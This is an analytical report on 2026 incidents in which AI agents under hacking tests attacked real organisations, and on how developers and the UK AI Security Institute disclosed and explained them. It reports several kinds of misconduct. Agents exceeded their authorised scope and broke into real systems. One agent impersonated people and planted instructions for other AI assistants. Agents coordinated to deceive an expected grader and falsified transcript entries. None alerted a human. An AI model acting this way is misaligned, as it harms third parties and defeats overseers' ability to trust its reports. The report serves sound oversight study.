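# How AI developers respond when tests find their models misbehaving

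## Who tests AI models and how a finding reaches the public

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release and often afterwards. Government institutes, non-profits and commercial contractors also test them. Sometimes a test finds that a model has deceived someone, disobeyed its instructions, or attacked a computer system outside the test. The developer then has to decide whom to tell and how soon, how to explain the behaviour, and how far to let outsiders investigate its cause. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that models under test had acted against real organisations on the live internet.

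### The testers

Developers still do much of the testing themselves, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review. Google DeepMind combines automated tests with red-teaming, in which specialists try to get around a model's safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions or repetition. In-house staff can test a model during training and change it before anyone outside has seen it, but they work for the company whose product they are judging.

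A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models. Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They drew 1,120 distinct findings from these reports for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*

Evaluators differ in what they depend on. Country News reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has access to advanced models under voluntary agreements with the major labs, so the access lasts only as long as the labs are willing. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies or gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a great deal of free model access from the companies, and AISI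 is among its funders. Irregular is a business that supplies simulated targets and runs hacking tests on them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls Irregular a partner and also discusses it among the vendors Anthropic relies on, which makes Anthropic a customer of the company testing its models.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but for another organisation, have appeared since October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

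### Inside a cyber test

The incidents of 2026 came out of tests of hacking ability. Most such tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Anthropic began running these in February 2025 with a set of forty challenges. A more elaborate version uses a cyber range, which is an entire simulated network. In a test that AISI ran in July 2026, the prompt told each agent (a model working by itself over many steps with software tools) to act as a cybersecurity expert, compromise three connected environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. These exercises usually don't prescribe a method, because testers mainly want to see whether the model can find one.

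The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions away from other systems. Sandboxes differ in which systems they block. AISI put its agents in virtual machines that cut them off from the rest of the institute's infrastructure but left them access to the public internet. AISI's *Incident Report* was therefore correct to state that no agent had escaped the sandbox. The blogger Willison (2026) also had reason to be surprised that there was no network sandboxing at all.

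AISI opened that route deliberately so that agents could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. For the same test, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that run alongside a model and block requests or outputs that look like misuse for hacking. If someone asks for a working exploit, the filter can block the answer even when the model would have written it, so a test with the filter on would measure the filter rather than the model's abilities. Anthropic gives much the same reason for running its own capability tests without the safeguards it ships. It says it needs to know what the underlying model can do before it can design protections to match.

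Permissive test conditions are set-ups that remove safeguards or grant internet access to show the most a model can do. How permissive they are varies. Anthropic's models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring for misuse, but they kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions the company sometimes tests. Testers could therefore still observe any restraint the training had instilled, with little else to hold the models back. Most of Anthropic's cyber tests have no internet access, and the model is told so in the prompt. Irregular's environments were also supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration left them connected.

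Developers often respond to an adverse finding by pointing to the test conditions, a practice called context framing in this report. For example, OpenAI (2026) opened its 4 August post about two outside tests by explaining that some cyber evaluations use lowered safeguards and do not show how models ordinarily behave in public products.

### Why a capability test can reveal a propensity

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do without being asked. The ability to write a convincing phishing email is a capability. If a model is told only to find a flag and it sends a phishing email to a stranger, that is evidence of a propensity.

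AISI ran its challenge 122 times across seven models to measure capability and compare an older cyber range with a new one. Such a test can also reveal misconduct, because the log records every choice an agent makes as it pursues a hard goal over many hours with a free choice of means. In ten runs AISI found unsanctioned actions, meaning things a model does outside the scope its testers or operators authorised, such as registering accounts with real outside companies. The worst case involved fake identities and a real software maintainer. The agent had no instructions either to deceive or to avoid deception. AISI wrote that telling a model not to deceive had not previously seemed clearly necessary if it had alignment training, the part of training meant to instil acceptable conduct.

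AISI partly attributed the behaviour to the difficulty of the task and to a faulty prompt. In some runs, the prompt made it look as if no permitted solution existed, which may push a model towards forbidden ones. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

Accidental findings like these make it hard to estimate how often models misbehave. AISI could not estimate how likely the behaviour would be in other settings, and Anthropic cautioned that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison between models. Properly measuring a model's propensity to misbehave requires a test designed for that purpose. Irregular has studied whether AI agents can decide on their own to carry out an offensive cyber operation. METR, which for years mainly measured what agents could do, now also studies whether they might take actions no human intended.

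Any such test is harder to interpret because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. During one of Anthropic's exercises, its model Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that uploading a malicious software package to the real internet would be a real attack. Although the internet and the package were both real, it then concluded that the setting must be simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

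When a model misbehaves in a test run, the cause can be a set-up failure, an alignment failure or both. A set-up failure is a fault in the test environment or its instructions, such as a live connection in a system that the prompt describes as sealed. An alignment failure is a fault in what the model is inclined to do, such as continuing an attack after recognising that the target belongs to a real company. Anthropic judged its incidents closer to set-up failures, but conceded that the distinction is not perfectly sharp.

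### From the log to the public

Each run leaves a transcript, which records the model's inputs, its actions and, where kept, its written reasoning. Whoever runs the test holds the transcript first, and may not know for a while what it contains. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dates from April 2026. The company started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The three-month delay arose because Anthropic had not read the transcripts closely enough and not, by its account, because it decided to conceal the incidents. It has acknowledged that it and Irregular could both have read the transcripts more closely.

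AISI found its case faster and in a different way. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. They then checked all the runs using automated scanning and expert reading. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages. METR (2026) also made an initial scan of its past evaluations and reported no evidence so far of agents hacking third parties.

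The evaluator then informs the developer. AISI contained the activity on 28 July and informed OpenAI on 3 August; Irregular informed OpenAI of a separate incident on 29 July. Until it reports, the evaluator controls what the developer knows. A developer can also alert the evaluator, as Anthropic did on 27 July when it told Irregular about the problem it had found in its own transcripts. Evaluators may also restrict information internally. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information, including its access to unreleased models, into six confidentiality levels and limits access to the most sensitive even among its own staff.

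Once the developer learns of a finding, it knows far more than outsiders do, because only it can see how it trained the model. Outsiders can therefore hardly begin a root-cause investigation without the developer's help. This is an inquiry into why a model misbehaved, including how its training produced the behaviour. If a model faked an endorsement of its own code, for instance, investigators might search the training data for tasks that rewarded similar tricks. The Decoder reported METR's proposal that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones this way, with independent researchers conducting the investigation or at least reviewing the result.

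The organisations affected by a model's misbehaviour tend to know the least about it. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, the code-hosting site where its agents had been active, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to warn users. Some of these parties would probably never have found out if the testers had not told them. The need to protect affected organisations also limits what the public sees. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript but withheld the others for this reason.

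When an outside evaluator writes the report, the developer may see a draft, and the contract determines what it can do with it. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit certain reports to companies for approval. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could not veto publication and received a draft one week ahead as a courtesy. But they had a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from an outside report before publication. Any of them could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested.

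Terms for evaluators still vary, even within one company. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and only those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Redactions can limit what evaluators publish even when the company has no veto. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR assessed how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating, using internal data the company provided between mid-August and late October 2026, and that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

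### Three forms of disclosure

Findings reach the public in one of three forms. One is the system card, a document the developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The card for Mythos 5 included results on two benchmarks for finding new software vulnerabilities. System cards can also include outside evaluators' work, and METR has referred readers to them for further discussion of its evaluations. The developer writes the card and picks the release date, so readers see what the company knew by then and chose to include.

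An incident post reports on a particular event and comes out quickly. Anthropic published its post on 30 July, a week after it started reading transcripts, and OpenAI published one on 4 August, the day after hearing from AISI. Such posts are provisional, and Anthropic corrected a detail in its own within days. The organisation publishing the post usually has to explain its own conduct. AISI's incident report, too, had to explain the institute's decision to leave internet access open.

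Outside reports take longer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their account of the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure. According to the redaction summary at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what is marked in the text.

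Developers do not have to reply publicly to a finding, however it is disclosed. Casper and colleagues looked for replies to 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, they found no specific and proportionate measure that the company had publicly documented and tied to the finding. Some companies may have fixed the problem without saying so, but outsiders cannot check this.

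## What the tests of 2026 found

In nearly every incident that developers and testers disclosed between July and September 2026, a model instructed to hack a simulated target ended up acting against a real one. The models reached real targets in different ways. In Irregular's tests, a misconfiguration gave the models internet access from an environment that should have been sealed. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around them and then broke into Hugging Face.

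### Irregular's tests

Anthropic searched all 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, spread over six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is little evidence of how a model behaves once it has reached a real system, because in most of the runs Claude presumably never came close to reaching a stranger's computer. The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real, and that behavior is more informative than the rate.

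Opus 4.7, the oldest of them, accounts for four of the six runs. The fictional company in its exercise shared a name with a real website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact of the three incidents. In all four runs the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In its general analysis, Anthropic gives that explanation for every run in which a model recognised a real system and carried on, but in its account of this incident it gives the explanation for only two of the four.

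Mythos 5 wrote that uploading a malicious package would be a real attack, but then concluded that the internet wasn't real. To upload the package, it needed an account with the public registry, which required an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, all of which failed, before finding an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model's code sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

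After its early doubts, Mythos 5 never reconsidered whether the situation was real. When automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic thinks that a human participant would probably have realised from the effort involved that this was no longer just a test, and that the model's conduct fell short regardless of what the model believed. The registry's security systems eventually removed the package.

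The third model was an internal one that Anthropic uses for research. When it couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. For most of the run, it treated the machines it reached as part of the exercise. It later concluded that the compromised machine was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped without prompting. Anthropic acknowledges that even this model went further than it should have.

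Anthropic cautiously reads the sequence as consistent with newer models responding better. Three incidents are weak support for that, and the models did not face the same evidence. Opus 4.7's victim had the same name that appeared in the exercise, which is some reason to take it for the intended target. The research model had come across a company unrelated to its task, so the mistake was easier to notice. Mythos 5 also fits the trend poorly, because it is newer than Opus 4.7 and behaved worse than any other model in AISI's test. Anthropic has since reported a fourth hacking incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

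The same problem affected other developers' models that Irregular was testing. The OpenAI case closely resembles that of Opus 4.7. The name of a fictional target again matched a real domain, and OpenAI's model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. The model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Irregular had identified no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way when OpenAI published. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named the business, so outsiders cannot tell whether two models attacked the same one. OpenAI wrote that the model mistook the site for part of the simulation but quoted none of its reasoning, so the case is harder to judge than Anthropic's, where readers can at least learn at what stage each model had doubts.

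Less is publicly known about Meta's case. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports Meta's confirmation that one of its models exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service after Irregular's error gave the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of Mann's unnamed sources said that it also changed the company's internal systems. If so, that was potentially more damaging than the copying of data in the Opus 4.7 case. Meta has said that its model neither escaped a secure testing space nor carried out an advanced attack. This doesn't contradict Mann's source, because a model with an open connection and a basic flaw to exploit can alter someone's systems without doing either. Meta told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts, according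 to Ticong's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

In May, during a task about a fictional company, Google's Gemini broke into three real ones. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) traced the incident to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used login details from public records online in the other two. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model believed that the websites were part of its test. Google also said that Gemini stopped itself each time before doing further damage. These two statements are somewhat hard to reconcile. If Gemini believed the sites were part of the test, it had no obvious reason to stop once inside, unless it changed its mind along the way. In that case, the most useful thing to know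 would be when it did.

ETV Bharat contrasts Gemini with Claude, which it says carried on after realising that the companies were real. Opus 4.7 did this, but Anthropic's research model stopped, and Mythos 5 had persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

Excluding Anthropic's fourth incident, the four developers reported eight compromised organisations in total, or fewer if two models compromised the same one. The methods were mostly elementary. Anthropic's models exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords and well-known flaws, and OpenAI's model also appears to have used a basic method. These cases reveal little about the limits of the models' abilities, but they suggest that a model with a network connection and a goal it can't reach by the intended route can harm a stranger without exceptional skill.

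### The AISI test

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so a false assurance that the network was sealed cannot account for what they did. But their prompt did not explain how they were allowed to use that access. AISI's counts break down as follows. The row for the other five models and the figure of nine runs for Mythos 5 are calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
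|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, but this probably overstates how often it would do so from a clean start. The runs were not independent, because one agent's transgression made the next one's easier. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts and materials. Later agents found the messages and did so. Even the GPT-5.6 Sol run involved an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view.

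The zeros also deserve caution, because the five other models had only about nine runs each if they shared their 44 runs evenly. A model that misbehaves in one run out of twenty would complete nine runs without misbehaving more often than not.

The worst case lasted about a day and a half, according to Willison's description of the timeline in AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found an open-source project that it seems to have wrongly connected with the exercise. It proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code, and added a note that it had reviewed the change and thought it ready to accept. It researched the project's two maintainers and emailed both under invented personas. It planted instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and follow them. It also left a fake automated message for the next AI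 agent to come along, claiming that the change already had approval.

Then a user warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also used a second account of its own to vouch for the code. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to post this endorsement a few minutes after its denial so that the two would not look coordinated. The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification. The agent also considered returning under a new identity.

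The timing of that endorsement is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the rules. The agent was working out how a human reader would judge the exchange and arranging the evidence accordingly. AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agent thought the reader was a real person, and an agent that believed it was in a very elaborate exercise might have written the same thing. AISI still considers this the clearest case it has seen of autonomy and deception appearing in the real world without specific prompting.

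GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder, and neither involved an attempt to deceive a person. According to OpenAI, the model used the token it had found to test whether a machine in the simulated network was checking GitHub for updates. It registered accounts with outside network services and tried to get around limits on its requests. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code meant for the simulated network. The setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. AISI counted both actions as unsanctioned because they used real services outside the range and the task did not require them.

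For the most part, people prevented the damage. A maintainer rejected the malicious change despite the invented supporters. A member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment, so the agent briefly had access to that environment but to nothing more important. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but judged that several attempts failed only narrowly, because they were stopped by someone being alert rather than by a technical barrier.

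### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on the test. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but all could fetch software from the same internal package store.

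Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. They based the estimate on roughly 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. OpenAI's technical report describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and never intended for release. OpenAI had switched off the cyber classifiers, but neither model was a "helpful-only" version. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had not built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

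Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to break into by the specified route. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 tasks, or 22 per cent. Both figures can be right if models have sometimes found the flag by a route the task did not allow. Misconduct was strongly linked to OpenAI's unsolved set, which accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer it let them work.

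#### From notes to a message board

The agents began leaving each other notes during training, two months before the attack, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that referred to online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note in the store to ask whether anyone had a protein database it was missing. Others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet.

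A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI's responders linked the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' traffic took the store offline on 4 July. OpenAI then closed the vulnerability and moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

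The agents had a new message board within about a day. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while the earlier board existed, so the habit remained after the messages were cleared. OpenAI later reviewed one training run that contributed to the model and found that probing of forbidden infrastructure became more frequent as training went on, and that such behaviour was sometimes rewarded.

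The agent that started the new board had spent hours on its task before deciding the task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, but most of the others may never have come across the board. Agents that did come across it usually took part.

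Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and took it to mean that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. OpenAI used no such grader, and Wijk and colleagues point out that the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Much of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to fool the grader they expected.

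The attempt became surprisingly well organised. An agent with a large remaining budget took over from the board's founder and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents developed conventions for reserving shared resources and vetoing each other's plans, though these sometimes broke down. Some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own chances on the task but might help the others. Agents that hesitated faced pressure from others. One tried to put off an experiment it had agreed to, but went ahead after another agent told it that its own score was lost anyway and the result would save hundreds.

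#### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to get private data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that were active on the board while the attack was growing.

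By that afternoon the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI counted 41 production servers on which its agents executed code. They obtained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They went from a single server to administrative control across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, to use as a launching point, and stored stolen material in a user's account at another, unnamed company.

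At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the attack lost most of its force. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped at once and the investigators had not seen agents discussing a point at which many budgets would run out together. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then some agents had returned to OpenAI's own package store and regained administrator access. On 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's later flagship Astra, found key material left over from the earlier activity. They used it to take administrator control of the store again, and from there got into OpenAI's cloud systems.

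The two accounts of the attack disagree somewhat about its purpose. OpenAI presents it mainly as a search for answers, an example of the familiar problem of models looking for shortcuts to a reward. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could deceive it. Wijk's team examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60 per cent. Solutions or other agents' records were a motive for 89 and the main motive for about 30 per cent. The difference matters because an agent that learns to deceive the grader can spoil any number of results, not just the one it would spoil by stealing an answer.

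These percentages are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol produced the classifications and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. They also relied on the same model for most of their reading, though it had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and warned that its summaries may be too charitable.

#### What the agents knew

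Ignorance explains much less of the agents' behaviour here than in Irregular's tests. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the exercise. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. A third decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

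In one exchange, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had got hold of. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. Mythos 5 used social engineering in AISI's test two weeks later. One exchange among tens of thousands is not enough to rank the models, but it shows that an agent could obey a limit on deceiving people while ignoring the one on breaking into their computers.

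No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for cases in which an agent had considered doing so and found between three and six. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one.

#### Falsified records

The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so they put a lot of work into altering them. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed interest in doing this. Over several days, the agents developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another, or to change the output that a command appeared to return. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain entries falsified in these ways.

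All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". Setting up the trick also left visible traces earlier in the transcript. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries, apparently without success. In their written reasoning, which they made no effort to disguise, they named the automated grader as the target. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents intended to deceive human reviewers, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion in its own review.

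The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the tampering worked. Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These statements can both be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they could not rule out having missed it, because a more sophisticated forgery would be designed to be harder to detect.

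## The developers' case: the test conditions were not those of ordinary use

In AISI's test, the agents were told to attack and had no cyber classifiers, an open internet connection and, in the worst case, about a day and a half to use it. Hardly any customer could recreate those conditions with a released model. Developers therefore argue that misconduct in such a test is weak evidence about their products, and the argument has merit. If everyone treated each alarming result as if it came from ordinary use, developers would have a reason to stop giving testers models without filters, and the public would learn less about those models.

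*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a blunt version of the argument from outside the companies. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute. She thinks that calling this "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions that made the incidents possible, and she worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Her argument only partly helps the developers, because some of the people who made those decisions work for the companies that trained the models.

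### Four claims

The developers' argument combines four claims: the safeguards were off, the prompt set no limits on internet use, the model believed it was in a simulation, and the task was broken or impossible. Nobody has made all four with equal confidence about every incident. The table shows which claims the developers or AISI made about the tests at AISI and Irregular.

| Test | Safeguards off | No limits on internet use | Model believed it was in a simulation | Task broken or impossible |
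|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, both models | Yes | Yes | Left open in August | By AISI, for some runs |
| Irregular, Claude models | Yes | Partly | Yes, but qualified in September | Partly, in September |
| Irregular, OpenAI's model | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only the claim about safeguards applies to every row of the table. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, repeats it for both the Irregular and the AISI incidents. In July, the company had gone further, writing that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did in Irregular's tests.

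In September Anthropic (2026) published evidence for that. It ran the cyber classifiers of three released models over the transcripts of the three July incidents. All the classifiers triggered almost immediately, probably because the opening instructions describe an attack. This alone proves little, since a classifier that reacts to the instructions would stop a well-behaved model just as quickly. So Anthropic also scored the actions in the transcripts without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each transcript, and a single flagged turn is enough to end a session.

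That is good evidence that Anthropic's general-release products would have stopped these particular attacks, but general release may not be the right comparison for Mythos 5. Anthropic supplies that model only to selected cybersecurity partners, according to Kumari (2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Those partners' ordinary use of it is presumably more like AISI's test than a typical customer's use of Claude is.

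AISI's agents had internet access but no instructions on how to use it. In Irregular's tests, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but was given no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. That explanation is plausible when a model strays onto a stranger's server while looking for its target, but much weaker when an agent invents people to vouch for its code, because few people would expect to have to forbid that in writing.

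Anthropic made the fullest case in July that a model had mistaken real systems for a simulation. It argued that Claude had read that there was no internet access, and so took the real systems it found for parts of the exercise. It added that test builders commonly include realistic details, so realism is not clear evidence that a target is real. That is a fair point, because testers work hard to make a fake company look genuine, and a model that took every convincing detail as proof that it had reached the real world would be useless for the test. OpenAI made the same claim about its model in Irregular's test, and Google about Gemini. But nobody made it about the AISI test in August, and the outside investigators' findings on the Hugging Face attack make it an unlikely explanation there.

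The claim that tasks were broken came mainly from the tester, AISI, whose faulty prompt had made the task look impossible in some runs. OpenAI did not use this argument in its statement of 4 August, although it might have helped its case. Later that month, OpenAI linked most of the misconduct in the Hugging Face case to tasks that no model had ever solved. Anthropic made a similar point in September, when it admitted that it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution in scope.

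### Three statements about the AISI test

AISI and OpenAI both published accounts on 4 August, and CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* covered both. Anthropic responded on X. All three described the test conditions in much the same way. AISI wrote that the conditions do not reflect how the public gets access to frontier models, and OpenAI wrote that they "did not reflect ordinary deployment". Anthropic, in the statement that Financial Express quoted, called the conditions "not representative of any of our production models".

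AISI had changed the setup around Mythos 5, not the model itself, which Anthropic counted among its production models in September. Anthropic's wording is the easiest to misread, because it could suggest that AISI had tested something other than a product.

Anthropic also borrowed AISI's phrase "deliberately permissive conditions". AISI had used it to explain how it measures capability, while Anthropic used it as a reason for caution about applying the result to its products. Both uses are legitimate.

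The three organisations draw different conclusions. OpenAI concluded that the industry needs better testing arrangements. It promised to review how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees their scope, assesses requests for internet access, and sets rules for monitoring, handling credentials and stopping a run. These measures are sensible, and all of them concern the model's surroundings. OpenAI attributed the incidents to test configurations combined with "the advancing capabilities of the recent models". It did not announce an inquiry into why GPT-5.6 Sol had chosen to use another agent's access token, or any change to the model's training.

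OpenAI was, however, more exact than Anthropic about what the agents had permission to do. It acknowledged that AISI had authorised them to attack the simulated networks but not to interact with outside systems. It then added that nobody had explicitly told them how they could use the open internet. Readers can tell from this account that there was a boundary and that the prompt described it incompletely. Anthropic, in the passages Financial Express quoted, mentioned only the missing restrictions, so a reader might think there was no boundary.

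Anthropic said it would examine Claude's reasoning and run its own analyses to find out how the model had understood its situation and what had caused its behaviour. It published its findings on 23 October in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The company again pointed out that the usual safeguards had been absent and that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which Anthropic said had been AISI's standard practice but no longer was. But it also made a concession missing from the August statement. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic called the model's attempts to manipulate the maintainer a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in any internal evaluation. It maintained that the model had no goals of its own and had concentrated on its assigned task throughout.

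AISI attached more caveats to its finding than either company did. It had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, and could not yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere or when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The configurations it had tested were not on sale, and it knew of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It also wrote that its own choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree. It said it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

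Despite these caveats, AISI concluded that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention". The test conditions do little to weaken this modest claim, because one case is enough to show that something is possible. The caveats matter a great deal for estimating how often a released model would do the same, which AISI did not claim to know.

AISI also questioned, in effect, whether ordinary public use is the right standard. In its view, the summer's incidents showed a shift in where harm may come from, towards capable agents that work inside a laboratory or with privileged access and go beyond what anyone authorised. Reduced safeguards may be normal in those settings. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no public deployment to compare with the test.

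### Set-up failure or alignment failure

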